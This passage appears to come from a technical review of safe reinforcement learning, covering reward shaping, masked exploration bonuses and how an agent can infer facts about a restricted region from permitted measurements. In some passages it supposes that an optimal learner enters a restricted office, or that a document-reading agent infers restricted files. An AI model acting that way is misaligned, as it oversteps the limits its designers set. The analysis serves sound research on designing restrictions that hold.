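$$A(s_t,a_t) = \sum_{k} (\gamma\Lambda)^k\, \mathbf{1}[s_{t+k+1} \neq s_{\text{unsafe}}]\, \Delta_{t+k}$$

Here $\Lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later residuals. Entering the unsafe state now counts as neither better nor worse than expected.

Masking the residual is not enough, because the value estimate $V$ also learns from experience. When an episode ends early, the usual method records every missing reward as zero. In a task where each step has a negative reward, these zeros would give risky tiles high values. MCPO therefore splits $V$ into separate predictions of the reward one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on, and discards the prediction errors from the moment the agent enters the unsafe state. If four episodes out of ten end at the third step,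 the predictions for the fourth step learn only from the other six. The program makes 32 of these predictions and uses one more estimate for all later rewards.

MCPO does not mask the estimates used for the safety constraint, so the constraint can still limit how often the agent enters the unsafe state. It is the only part of MCPO that discourages entry.

The researchers compared MCPO with CPO on two tasks with continuous movement. In the navigation task, an agent crosses a square containing unsafe areas, and its reward at each step is minus its distance from the goal. They tried two layouts:

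- In LakeWorld, the unsafe reward was −500. CPO mostly avoided the unsafe areas and took a longer path than necessary, while MCPO found a shorter one within the constraint. When the unsafe reward fell to −5,000, CPO avoided all risk, but MCPO's performance did not change.
- In CoastWorld, the unsafe reward was 0, higher than any reward for an ordinary step. CPO learned to seek out the unsafe areas. MCPO took less risk and also found a shorter path.

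In the foraging task, the agent collects six of eleven patches, and the more valuable patches are generally more dangerous. For example, one gives a reward of 100 but ends the episode half the time, while five safe patches give 10 each. With an unsafe reward of −500, MCPO chose more valuable patches than CPO did.

These results support the claim that MCPO ignores the unsafe reward, but they don't show that it is the safer algorithm. The researchers judged performance on episodes the agent completed, so a failure on the way to a valuable patch did not count against it. They also chose constraints that allowed failure in 80 or 90 per cent of episodes, because the algorithms differ most at those levels.

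MCPO also relies on the unsafe state ending the episode. A robot can leave a restricted office and collect rewards elsewhere, and the residuals for those later steps would still contribute to the estimated advantage of entering the office. A designer would have to adapt the method before using it for restricted states.

### Potential-based shaping

Researchers have also studied which extra rewards leave an agent's best behaviour unchanged. Adding extra rewards to help an agent learn is called reward shaping, and it can go wrong. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes a 1998 experiment in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle received extra reward for progress towards a goal. The agent learned to ride in circles and collect the progress reward repeatedly.

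Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of extra reward that makes such circling pointless:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The potential $\Phi$ can be any function that gives each state a number, such as its closeness to the goal. The agent gains reward when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses it again when it moves back. If we add up these rewards over an episode of $N$ steps, everything cancels except the two ends:

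$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

In an endless task, the first term on the right goes to zero. In a task that ends, it is zero if every terminal state has a potential of zero, which *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives as the standard condition. The remaining term, $-\Phi(s_0)$, depends on where the agent started but not on what it did. Every policy's value therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policies stay the same. The abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations* adds that the potential-based form is also necessary. Without further assumptions about the environment, an extra reward of any other form may make a worse policy optimal.

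A masked count-based bonus is not potential-based. Suppose the visit counts are fixed and the robot can make a two-step round trip from the lobby to either a storage room or the restricted office. Under a potential-based reward, the potential of the room in the middle cancels out, so the discounted total for either trip is $-(1-\gamma^2)\,\Phi(\text{lobby})$. But if the bonus is 0.5 in the storage room and 0.1 in the lobby, and the discount factor is 0.9, the trip to the storage room earns $0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.59$ and the trip to the masked office earns only 0.09, so no potential that depends on the state alone can produce both totals.

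Masking can turn a potential-based bonus into one that is not potential-based. In an endless task, a constant bonus $c$ in every state corresponds to a potential of $-c/(1-\gamma)$ everywhere and changes no optimal policy. Masking that bonus in one office makes the two round trips yield different bonuses. Many bonuses are not potential-based even before masking. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) notes that this is true of E3B and NovelD, two bonuses for novelty within a single episode.

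A designer cannot use a potential to keep the robot out of the office permanently. Suppose the office has a potential of −1 and every other room has 0. The robot loses 0.9 on entering and gains 1 on leaving, one step later. Discounted to the moment of entry, the total is $-0.9 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0$, so the shaping rewards for passing through cancel out. The theorem that keeps the shaping reward from changing the task also keeps it from being a lasting deterrent. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose starting action values include the potential. A low potential for the office is therefore equivalent to a pessimistic initial estimate of its value, which experience can correct.

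### Converting an exploration bonus

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, found a way to give almost any exploration bonus this protection. They let the potential depend on the agent's whole history instead of only its present state. In practice, the agent receives its bonuses as usual until the last step of the episode, when the program takes them all back:

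$$F'_{N-1} = -\sum_{n=0}^{N-2} \gamma^{\,n+1-N} F_n$$

If the bonuses are 1 and then 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.9, the amount subtracted on the third and last step is $1/0.81 + 0.5/0.9 \approx 1.79$. This is more than the 1.5 the agent received because later rewards are discounted more. The discounted total is exactly zero, but the agent takes a while to learn this, and the bonuses can guide its exploration in the meantime.

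Their proof requires that a bonus not depend on the agent's future actions. A masked bonus meets this condition, so a designer could convert one. But the best policies under the converted bonus would be the same as for the task alone, with or without the mask, so a fully trained robot would still go through the office if that were the shortest delivery route.

The conversion also has a practical flaw. When every step gives a positive bonus and the last one carries a large penalty, the agent may learn that states near the end of an episode are bad, although the goal is often there. Forbes and colleagues therefore also tested a normalised version, which subtracts the running average bonus from each step's bonus before calculating the final penalty.

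Normalisation subtracts the average bonus, so a masked zero becomes negative. If the average is 0.3 and a familiar corridor has a bonus of 0.1, the corridor ends up at −0.2 and the masked office at −0.3. But if the programmer applies the mask after the subtraction, the office stays at 0 and looks better than the corridor. The mask would then attract the agent to the office instead of deterring it, at least until the deduction at the end of the episode corrected this. This follows from the formula, and Forbes and colleagues did not test a mask.

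### The DoorKey and cliff-walking experiments

DoorKey is a small grid world in which the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, which gives a reward of 1. An episode lasts at most 640 steps. Forbes and colleagues used a count-based bonus of $\alpha/n$, where $n$ counts the agent's visits to the same position in that episode, whether or not it had the key.

Such a bonus can make an agent delay going to the goal. According to their formula, an agent that waits one step loses $1-\gamma$ in reward and gains a bonus of $\alpha/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of visits it has made to the tile. With $\alpha = 0.025$ and $\gamma = 0.995$, the loss is 0.005, so waiting is worthwhile on any tile the agent has visited no more than three times. With $\alpha = 0.005$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, waiting is never worthwhile because the loss is 0.01 and the bonus is at most 0.005.

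Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, extended the method by letting the program take back each bonus after a fixed delay instead of at the end of the episode. The table gives the average number of steps per episode at the end of training, where fewer is better:

| Reward scheme | Weak bonus ($\alpha$ of 0.005), discount factor 0.99 | Stronger bonus ($\alpha$ of 0.02), discount factor 0.995 | Strongest bonus ($\alpha$ of 0.025), discount factor 0.995 |
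|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 35.9 | 634.8 | 634.8 |
| Plain bonus | 37.3 | 60.5 | 62.0 |
| Repaid at the end | 37.1 | 635.9 | 634.7 |
| Repaid at the end, normalised | 36.4 | 51.8 | 51.2 |
| Repaid after 10 steps, normalised | 36.8 | 37.1 | 38.0 |

Figures near 635 mean the agent almost never reached the goal. In the two harder settings, the plain bonus made the task learnable, but the agent still wasted steps. Subtracting each bonus ten steps after it was given removed most of that waste. Subtracting all the bonuses at the end without normalisation was no better than having no bonus at all. All of these subtraction schemes have the same guarantee about the best policy, so the guarantee is of very little use for predicting how well an agent will learn.

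In the cliff-walking task, an agent starts at one end of a cliff and must reach a goal at the other. The reward is −1 for each ordinary step, −100 for stepping off the cliff and +100 for reaching the goal. The best path runs along the edge and takes 13 moves, for a total reward of 88. The agent can easily find this path without a bonus, so the researchers deliberately added an unhelpful one to test whether conversion would stop the distraction. They used random network distillation, multiplied the bonus by 1,000 and slowed the predicting network's learning so that the bonus would not fade.

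In the first paper, which averaged results over ten runs, the agent with the plain bonus never learned to reach the goal. The agent whose bonuses were subtracted at the end without normalisation also never learned to reach it. With normalisation, that agent earned as much task reward as an agent with no bonus.

The extended paper reran the experiment with somewhat different settings, including a much faster reduction in random moves, and the contrast was weaker. The agent with the plain bonus now caught up, but it took about 4,000 episodes, compared with about 500 for an agent with no bonus. In the final tests, only the agent with no bonus and the two whose bonuses were subtracted again after a single step took the best path in every run. On a longer cliff, the first paper had found a significant advantage for the normalised conversion over no bonus, but in the rerun the agent with no bonus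 was among the best. In both papers, a strong bonus could distract an agent from its task. How badly it does so, and how much conversion helps, seems to depend on the training settings.

### Long episodes

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the conversion in a harder environment, Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an agent without an exploration bonus rarely scores. The agent never scored a point with either version of the conversion, both of which cancel the bonus at the end of the episode.

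The final penalty caused this. To cancel a bonus from the start of an episode, the program has to divide it by $\gamma$ once for every step since. An episode can last 4,500 steps, and $1/0.99^{4500}$ is more than $10^{19}$. The researchers saw penalties of about this size in training. The policy collapsed almost immediately into standing still at every step.

Other methods with the same kind of guarantee also failed to beat the plain bonus. Subtracting each bonus one step after it was given did significantly worse than the plain bonus. Another method fades the bonus to zero by the middle of training, and its scores fell sharply as the bonus disappeared.

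The paper's own remedy keeps separate estimates of future task reward and future bonus. It lowers an action's bonus only if an inferior action would otherwise look worthwhile, and raises it only if a good action would otherwise look inferior. A version that phases in these corrections over training scored significantly higher than the plain bonus, with 20 runs of each. The guarantee holds once training has converged, if the estimates are accurate by then.

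### The final policy and the learning period

This theory all concerns what an agent should do, but a designer who restricts a state may care about what the agent finds out. Bahrpeyma organises shaping theory around whether a solution to the altered task also solves the original one and whether the altered task is easier to solve. Both could be true even if the robot had walked through every restricted office in its first hour of training. Under its final policy, the robot might never enter those offices again, but it would already have seen what was inside.

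Lidayan and colleagues come closer to covering the learning period. They treat a learning algorithm as a policy in a larger problem, where the state includes everything the agent has observed. They prove that shaping rewards with a potential defined on that whole history leaves the best learning algorithm unchanged. They also object to cancelling bonuses at the end of each episode, as Forbes and colleagues do, because what an agent has learned keeps its value after the episode ends.

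For ordinary reinforcement learning, they prove that a potential preserves nearly optimal behaviour in the long run if it is bounded and never decreases. One example is the number of different states the agent has visited. A designer could build a mask into this potential by counting only permitted states. Suppose the robot has visited 40 permitted rooms and the discount factor is 0.99. Entering a new permitted room gives a bonus of $0.99 \times 41 - 40 = 0.59$. Entering a familiar room gives $0.99 \times 40 - 40 = -0.40$, and so does entering a restricted office, whether or not the robot has been there before. The bonus therefore gives the robot no reason to prefer either the familiar room or the office, which is probably as close to neutral as a mask can get.

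Even this would not stop the robot from seeking information. Lidayan and colleagues define the best learning algorithm as the one that earns the most task reward over its lifetime. Such an algorithm seeks information whenever the expected gain in reward is greater than the reward lost in getting it. If tomorrow's delivery schedule is on the wall of a restricted office, the best learner may go in to read it.

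## Learning about a restricted region from measurements outside it

The robot can often infer part of what is inside a restricted office without entering it, from readings it takes elsewhere. A location mask does not reduce the exploration bonus for those readings. How much the robot can infer depends on how strongly the restricted facts correlate with facts it is permitted to learn.

### A model in which nearby points have similar values

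Suppose the robot measures the air temperature along a straight line through the building, and the middle of that line crosses a restricted office. The designer restricted the office because its temperature would show whether anyone has been working late.

A Gaussian process describes the robot's beliefs about the temperature at every point. At each point, the belief is a bell curve with a mean and a variance, and the variance measures how unsure the robot is. The kernel $k$ is a function that sets how strongly the temperatures at two points vary together. It is high for nearby points and falls towards zero with distance, at a rate set by the length-scale $\ell$. A reading at one point therefore changes the robot's beliefs about nearby points too.

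Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, give the standard formula for the variance at a point $x$ after $n$ readings:

$$\sigma_n^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}(x)^{\top}(\mathbf{K} + \sigma_\nu^2 \mathbf{I})^{-1}\,\mathbf{k}(x)$$

Here $\mathbf{k}(x)$ lists the kernel values between $x$ and each measured point, $\mathbf{K}$ holds the kernel values among the measured points, $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix and $\sigma_\nu^2$ is the variance of the measurement noise. If the variance starts at 1 and the robot takes a single reading at distance $d$, this becomes

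$$\sigma^2 = 1 - \frac{k(d)^2}{1 + \sigma_\nu^2}$$

Both formulas use the locations where the robot measured temperature, but not the temperatures it measured. So before the robot takes any readings, a designer who trusts the kernel can calculate how much a set of permitted readings would reveal.

A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, $k(d) = e^{-d^2/2\ell^2}$. With this kernel, one noiseless reading half a length-scale from a restricted point removes 78 per cent of the variance there. At one length-scale it removes 37 per cent, and at two about 2 per cent. If the robot's uncertainty about the office started at 2 degrees (one standard deviation), one such reading would reduce it to 0.94, 1.59 or 1.98 degrees, respectively.

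Noise weakens the effect, but the robot can reduce the noise by averaging repeated readings. If the noise variance is a quarter of the starting variance, one reading half a length-scale away removes 62 per cent of the starting variance, and ten readings at the same spot remove 76 per cent. Repeated readings there can never remove more than 78 per cent, so the robot has to measure somewhere else to learn more.

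### Irreducible uncertainty

Hübotter, Treven and colleagues (2024), in *Transductive Active Learning*, study a learner that can take readings only in an accessible set $S$ but has to predict the values at a set of targets $A$, some or all of which may lie outside $S$. They define the irreducible uncertainty at a point as the variance that would remain if the learner knew the function $f$ perfectly throughout $S$:

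$$\eta_S^2(x) = \operatorname{Var}[f(x) \mid f_S]$$

Inside $S$ this is zero. Outside, it is usually positive.

Their learner always takes the accessible reading that is expected to reduce its uncertainty about the targets most. They prove that after $n$ readings the variance at any target obeys

$$\sigma_n^2(x) \le \eta_S^2(x) + C\,\frac{\gamma_{A,S}(n)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\gamma_{A,S}(n)$ is the most information that $n$ readings in $S$ could give about $A$. For several common kernels, including the Gaussian, the last term shrinks to zero. The learner then ends up knowing as much about each target as anyone could find out from $S$.

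Hübotter and colleagues treat extrapolating from measurements in $S$ to a region $A$ outside it as the goal. If $S$ is the permitted part of a building and $A$ is a restricted office, the same result means that measurements in the permitted part can leak information about the office.

The theorem's proof assumes diminishing returns, meaning that a reading adds less information the more readings the learner already has. For Gaussian processes, Hübotter and colleagues show that this holds exactly when the targets include all of $S$. A restricted office lies outside $S$, so they would have to rely on an approximate version. The theorem also assumes that the learner picks readings for what they reveal about the targets, which a robot with a location mask doesn't do. If that robot explores the whole permitted area for the ordinary bonus, it needs more readings but reaches the same minimum, because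 irreducible uncertainty is by definition what remains when there is nothing left to learn from the permitted area.

The distance in the kernel need not be physical. Hübotter and colleagues also used their method to choose training images for a classifier, measuring similarity by the network's internal representation. The target images were not in the training set, and the method outperformed random selection and the other methods they tried. For an agent that reads documents, a restricted file could be close to permitted files on the same subject, and language models can make inferences of this kind from their training text.

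### Why smoothness decides how much stays hidden

Suppose the office is one length-scale wide, and consider the point in its middle. With the exponential kernel, $k(d) = e^{-d/\ell}$, only the temperatures at the two edges matter. Once the robot knows those, readings from farther away add nothing. If each edge is a distance $a$ from the middle, the formula gives

$$\sigma^2 = 1 - \frac{2e^{-2a/\ell}}{1 + e^{-2a/\ell}} = \tanh(a/\ell)$$

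Here $a$ is half a length-scale, so $\tanh(0.5)$, or 46 per cent, of the variance at the middle of the office remains even if the robot knows the temperature everywhere outside the office. Smoother kernels leave much less. The table gives the remaining share, calculated from the formulas for noiseless readings.

| Kernel | Functions it describes | Left after one reading at each edge | Left after learning everything outside |
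|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Continuous but jagged | 46% | 46% |
| Matérn 3/2, $(1+\sqrt{3}\,d/\ell)\,e^{-\sqrt{3}\,d/\ell}$ | Have a slope at every point, but no well-defined curvature | 17% | 9% |
| Gaussian | Have a slope, a curvature and every higher derivative | 3% | 0% |

When a function is smooth, readings taken close together reveal its slope as well as its value, and the slope at the office boundary shows how the function starts to change inside. For a Gaussian-kernel function, the readings also reveal the curvature, how the curvature changes, and every higher derivative. The value and all these derivatives together determine the function everywhere.

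Vazquez and Bect (2009), in *Pointwise consistency of the kriging predictor with known mean and covariance functions*, prove that the kernel determines whether readings outside a region can eliminate the variance inside it. Adding a bump to the temperature inside a restricted office would leave every permitted reading unchanged if the bump fell to exactly zero at the walls. The exponential and Matérn kernels allow such bumps, so no amount of permitted data can rule one out, and some variance must remain. The Gaussian kernel doesn't allow them, because any function in its class that is zero throughout one region is zero everywhere. With that kernel, sufficiently dense readings in any permitted region, however small, reduce the variance to zero throughout the building.

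In practice, a robot would fall well short of that limit because it has to estimate higher derivatives from tiny differences between neighbouring readings, and a little noise swamps those differences. Zero uncertainty is also justified only if the kernel is right. If someone turns on a heater in the office and the warmth hasn't reached the walls, a robot that assumes a Gaussian kernel could be certain of the wrong temperature.

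For rough functions, a designer can protect a sensitive point by restricting a wider area around it. With the exponential kernel, the point keeps 90 per cent of its variance if the nearest permitted readings are about 1.5 length-scales away on each side. With a Gaussian kernel, no margin is wide enough in theory, although noise in the readings would make a wide one effective.

### Safe exploration by inference

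Researchers working on safe exploration rely on this kind of inference. In a typical problem, an algorithm tunes a machine and must never try settings that break a safety limit. Like Wachi and Sui's agent, it may try only what it has already certified as safe. It uses a Gaussian process to infer from its measurements which untried settings it can also certify as safe.

Bottero and colleagues' method, Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration (ISE), chooses each measurement for what it will reveal about settings the algorithm has not yet certified. Let $S_n$ be the settings certified so far and $\Psi(z)$ a variable that is 1 if setting $z$ is safe and 0 if not. ISE picks

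$$x_{n+1} \in \arg\max_{x \in S_n}\ \max_{z}\ I_n\big(\{x,y\};\,\Psi(z)\big)$$

where $I_n$ is mutual information, the amount that a measurement $y$ at $x$ is expected to reduce uncertainty about $\Psi(z)$. The measurement has to come from a certified setting, but $z$ can be anywhere. This is nearly the reverse of a target mask, because ISE seeks out information about places it may not go.

In their main test, Bottero and colleagues drew 100 random safety functions of two variables from a Gaussian process and gave each method 100 measurements. They compared ISE with StageOpt, an established method that requires the designer to specify how fast the safety function can change. ISE certified at least as much of the space as StageOpt at every rate they tried, and about as much as a simpler rule that doesn't need the rate. All the methods broke the safety limit about equally often. ISE also certified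 the full safe region for the controller of a simulated pendulum, where the limit was a maximum swinging speed. On a cart balancing a pole, it was about as efficient as StageOpt.

ISE often measured at the edge of the certified region, where points inside correlate most strongly with points just outside. But an explorer can learn about the outside without aiming at it. To find out how much of the space a method could safely reach, the researchers ran a simple explorer that always measured the certified point whose value was most uncertain. Like a robot with a location mask, this explorer seeks novelty only where it may go. ISE eventually certified the same region as the simple explorer.

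*ActSafe*, an algorithm by As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), does something similar in reinforcement learning. The agent gets a bonus for visiting states and taking actions whose effects its model cannot yet predict well, but it may only use policies it has already certified as safe. The agent can certify more policies as the model improves, without having tried them. As and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the agent stays within its safety limit in every episode with high probability and finds a nearly optimal policy among those it can safely reach. In two simulated control tasks with Gaussian process models, the agent incurred no safety costs while exploring, whereas a version that ignored its own uncertainty did. On harder tasks with camera images, the agent first collected 200,000 steps of data without any penalty for unsafe behaviour. Those results are weaker evidence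 that an agent can learn about a restricted region from outside it, because the agent may have seen some of that region during the warm-up.

These experiments differ from a restricted office in two ways. ISE only has to determine a yes-or-no answer about each setting, which is less information than a designer may be trying to hide. Its certified region also grows, so it can keep measuring closer to the settings that are still uncertain. The walls of a restricted office are fixed, so the robot's uncertainty about the inside stops falling once it reaches the irreducible uncertainty.

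The approach is still in use. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) chooses measurements partly by how much they could enlarge the safe set, and *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) maximizes the information an agent collects, subject to safety constraints.

### What a target mask pays for

A target mask, unlike a location mask, pays only for what a reading reveals about permitted matters. Let $P$ stand for the unknown permitted facts and, from here on, let $R$ stand for the unknown facts about the restricted region. The chain rule of information theory splits the expected information gain from a reading $y$ into two parts:

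$$I(P,R;\,y) = I(P;\,y) + I(R;\,y \mid P)$$

$I(P;y)$ is the information the reading is expected to give about the permitted facts. $I(R;y \mid P)$ is the further information it is expected to give about the restricted facts once all the permitted facts are known. The target mask includes $I(P;y)$ in the bonus and leaves out $I(R;y \mid P)$.

The dropped part differs from the leak, $I(R;y)$, which is the total information that the reading reveals about the restricted facts. In an invented example, a light in a permitted corridor is on half the time, and someone is in the restricted office half the time. The light's state (on or off) matches the office's (occupied or empty) 90 per cent of the time. The robot can look at the light or into the office through a glass wall. The table gives the information in bits. Its fourth column shows a stricter mask, which rewards only what the reading would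 reveal about the light to someone who already knew whether the office was occupied.

| What the robot looks at | Bonus with no mask, $I(P,R;y)$ | Bonus with a target mask, $I(P;y)$ | Bonus with a stricter mask, $I(P;y \mid R)$ | Learned about the office, $I(R;y)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The corridor light | 1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| The office, through the glass | 1 | 0.53 | 0 | 1 |

The robot earns the full one-bit bonus for looking at the light, with or without the target mask, even though the light makes it 90 per cent sure whether anyone is in the office. The mask also leaves the bonus unchanged for any other reading that depends only on permitted facts, because such a reading adds nothing about the office for someone who already knows those facts.

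The target mask reduces the bonus for looking through the glass from 1 bit to 0.53. The remaining 0.53 is for what the robot learns about the light by seeing the office. If the robot has already seen the light, it gets no bonus for looking through the glass. The mask therefore removes the bonus for curiosity about the office for its own sake, but still rewards the robot for using the office as a clue to something permitted.

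Applying the chain rule in the other order gives the stricter mask, which subtracts the whole leak from the unmasked bonus, so the robot never gets a bonus for looking through the glass. But it still gets a bonus of 0.47 bits for looking at the light, so it will probably look and then learn just as much about the office as before.

Planning ahead creates another gap. Suppose an indicator in the corridor is on when exactly one of two rooms is in use, a permitted laboratory that the robot can't see into and the restricted office. Each room is in use half the time, independently of the other. The indicator alone reveals nothing about the laboratory, and neither does the office. Together they reveal it completely. Under the target mask, a robot that looks through the glass and then at the indicator earns 0 bits and then 1 bit, worth 0.9 now with a discount factor of 0.9. A robot that never looks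 into the office earns nothing. The masked office again gives no bonus itself but leads to one, as it did on the way to the storeroom. (The stricter mask removes this incentive, but only by paying a full bit for looking at the indicator, even when the robot has learned nothing about the laboratory.)

In *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024) report an experiment that comes close to testing a target mask, though it was designed for another purpose. One of their algorithms could measure only at certified points and sought information only about the best result available among them. The researchers ran it on 50 pairs of random functions, one to maximize and one to set the safety limit. When the two functions were independent, the algorithm did very poorly because its objective did not reward measurements for what they revealed about safety. When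 a single function played both roles, it did about as well as an algorithm that deliberately explored beyond the certified region. Leaving the outside region out of the objective therefore limited what the algorithm learned about that region only when the function being maximized was unrelated to the one that set the safety limit.

### Lessons from nuisance parameters

Statisticians have long designed experiments to learn about some unknowns and not others, which they call nuisance parameters. The usual objective, like the target mask's, is the expected information about the unknowns of interest. The review *Optimal experimental design* (2024) notes that the best design for such an objective can differ drastically from the best design for learning about everything. A target mask could therefore change a robot's behaviour a great deal. *Deep Adaptive Model-Based Design of Experiments* (2026)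 uses the same objective to find policies that choose a sequence of experiments, each depending on earlier results.

To calculate the bonus, the program must average over its beliefs about both the wanted and the unwanted unknowns. A robot with a target mask therefore needs explicit beliefs about what is in the restricted office, which a count-based explorer doesn't have.

In *Bayesian Active Learning in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters*, Sloman, Bharti and colleagues (2023) point out that data can move a learner's estimate of the wanted quantity away from the truth if its beliefs about the nuisance parameters are wrong. In their example, a reading equals $\theta x_1 + \psi x_2$ plus noise, and the learner chooses the settings $x_1$ and $x_2$ to learn $\theta$. Suppose both settings are 1, the true value of $\theta$ is 1 and the true value of $\psi$ is 4. The reading will be near 5, and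 a learner that is confident $\psi$ is close to 0 will conclude that $\theta$ is about 5.

Sloman and colleagues prove that in extreme cases no finite amount of data lets the learner recover, and that learning about the nuisance parameters, the unknowns it isn't interested in, is critical to reducing the problem. The learner has to decide how many of its limited measurements to devote to them. For a masked robot, the nuisance parameters are the facts the designer is trying to hide. If permitted readings depend partly on what happens in the office, a robot that stays ignorant of the office may also get the permitted facts wrong, so a designer who wants the robot to get them right has a reason to weaken the mask.

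### The cost of limiting the leak

A designer could go beyond withholding payment and charge the robot for whatever a reading reveals about the office:

$$b = \beta\,\big[I(P;\,y) - \lambda\, I(R;\,y)\big]$$

In the example with the corridor light, the robot earns $0.53 - \lambda$ for looking through the glass and $1 - 0.53\lambda$ for looking at the light (with $\beta = 1$). If $\lambda$ is between 0.53 and about 1.9, the penalty deters the robot from looking through the glass but not from looking at the light. If $\lambda$ is higher, the robot is better off not looking at the light either, so it gives up one bit of permitted knowledge to avoid gaining about half a bit of restricted knowledge. Even then, a large enough task reward can outweigh the penalty.

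The program also has to calculate the penalty for each reading based on everything the robot already knows. The indicator alone reveals nothing about the office, and neither does a view into the laboratory if someone opens its door, but together they reveal whether the office is in use. A program that assessed each reading separately would penalize neither.

To enforce a limit instead of setting a price, the designer would have to blur the permitted readings before the robot sees them. Asoodeh, Diaz and colleagues (2015), in *Information Extraction Under Privacy Constraints*, calculate how much permitted information can survive this. In the notation used here, they look for a filtered reading $z$ that reveals as much as possible about $P$ while revealing at most $\varepsilon$ bits about $R$:

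$$g_\varepsilon = \max\, I(P;\,z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(R;\,z) \le \varepsilon$$

For the corridor light, the answer is $\varepsilon/0.53$. If the designer allows a leak of 0.1 bits, the robot can learn at most 0.19 of the light's 1 bit. One filter that achieves this hides the light at random 81 per cent of the time. The rest of the time, the robot sees the light and becomes 90 per cent sure whether the office is occupied. The leak exceeds the limit on those occasions, but not on average. *On Maximal Correlation, Mutual Information and Data Privacy* (2015), by three of the same researchers, notes deficiencies in mutual information as a measure of privacy and considers a correlation-based measure instead.

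For two quantities with a joint bell-curve distribution and correlation $\rho$, Asoodeh and colleagues find the best that a designer can do by adding Gaussian noise:

$$g_\varepsilon = \frac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(\frac{\rho^2}{2^{-2\varepsilon} + \rho^2 - 1}\right)$$

This formula applies directly to the temperature example. The table covers one permitted point and one restricted point, with the Gaussian kernel and a maximum leak of 0.1 bits. A leak of that size removes 13 per cent of the variance at the restricted point.

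| Distance between the points | Leak from an exact permitted reading | Permitted information the robot may keep | Share of the permitted point's variance it can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a length-scale | 1.09 bits | 0.13 bits | 17% |
| One length-scale | 0.33 bits | 0.31 bits | 35% |
| Two length-scales | 0.01 bits | No limit | 100% |

The limit reduces what the robot can learn almost only at permitted points close to the office. Two length-scales away, the robot can take an exact reading and stay well within the limit. Half a length-scale away, the designer has to add so much noise that the robot learns little more about the permitted point than about the restricted one. If the designer allows no leak at all ($g_0 = 0$), the robot is not allowed to learn anything about any permitted point whose temperature correlates with the office's, even weakly.

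That result doesn't hold for every kind of data. Suppose a permitted logbook records whether the office was in use each day, but 20 per cent of the entries are missing at random. Asoodeh and colleagues show that a filter can reveal which entries are missing and nothing else. The robot then learns 0.72 bits per day about the logbook but nothing about the office, because entries go missing regardless of what they would have recorded.

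## The alarm machine: when waiting reveals the withheld answer

Readings taken outside a restricted office can't reduce a robot's uncertainty below the irreducible minimum, but other restricted facts become known with time. A robot that never looks at tomorrow's delivery schedule will still know by tomorrow evening what the deliveries were. Viteri and colleagues' alarm machine is simple enough to show exactly what a bonus mask does in such a case.

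### The machine

The machine has an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. Its display can show a 0 or a 1 in either of two colours. It has three buttons, one for inspecting and two for playing. The agent's first press puts the machine into a mode that later presses cannot change.

If the agent inspects, the first digit on the display shows whether the alarm will ever ring, and the display then stays off. If the agent plays, the first digit is random and the display stays active. From then on, the agent's button presses determine the digit, while the colour is always a fresh coin toss. In both modes, every second step after the first is an alarm tick, when the agent observes whether the alarm is ringing. The agent cannot silence the alarm or change when it rings.

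For calculations that need beliefs, Viteri and colleagues assign a probability of 1/2 to the alarm never ringing, 1/4 to it ringing at the first tick, 1/8 to the second, and so on.

### Reproducing what another agent would have seen

Their test of exploration is whether an agent that behaved one way could use its own history to imitate the record of an agent that behaved another way. A decoder is a rule, possibly with coin tosses in it, that turns one history into such an imitation. It has to work without being told when or whether the alarm rings. The error of the best decoder, in the case where it does worst, is

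$$\delta(E,T) = \inf_{G}\,\sup_{\theta}\; d_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(G E(\theta),\, T(\theta)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the tick at which the alarm rings (or "never"), $E(\theta)$ is the probability distribution of the agent's own history, $T(\theta)$ is the distribution of the record to be imitated, and $G$ is the decoder. The total variation distance $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same event, so 0 means a perfect imitation and 1 a complete failure. One policy explores at least as well as another if, for every finite record the second could produce, the imitation error falls to zero as the first policy's history grows.

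An agent that inspects can imitate one that plays. It receives the same alarm observations, so the decoder copies them. The decoder can make up the digits and colours because the agent has information about how the display works.

The reverse is impossible. After a thousand silent ticks, an agent's history is the same whether the alarm will ring later or never, so the decoder must answer "never" with the same probability $q$ in both cases. It is wrong with probability $1-q$ if the alarm never rings and $q$ if it rings later, and at least one of these is 1/2 or more. Tossing a coin achieves exactly 1/2. More generally, an agent that inspects with probability $s$ has an error of $(1-s)/2$, however long it collects observations.

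This strict standard has the advantage of not depending on anyone's prior. For any decision with a payoff between 0 and 1, using the imitation instead of the real record lowers a person's best expected payoff by at most the error, whatever they believed beforehand.

### Ten silent ticks

By that standard, an agent that skips inspection never obtains the answer. Its beliefs give a very different impression. After $m$ silent ticks, the alarms that could still ring have a total prior probability of $2^{-(m+1)}$, so

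$$P(\text{never} \mid m \text{ silent ticks}) = \frac{1/2}{1/2 + 2^{-(m+1)}} = \frac{1}{1+2^{-m}}$$

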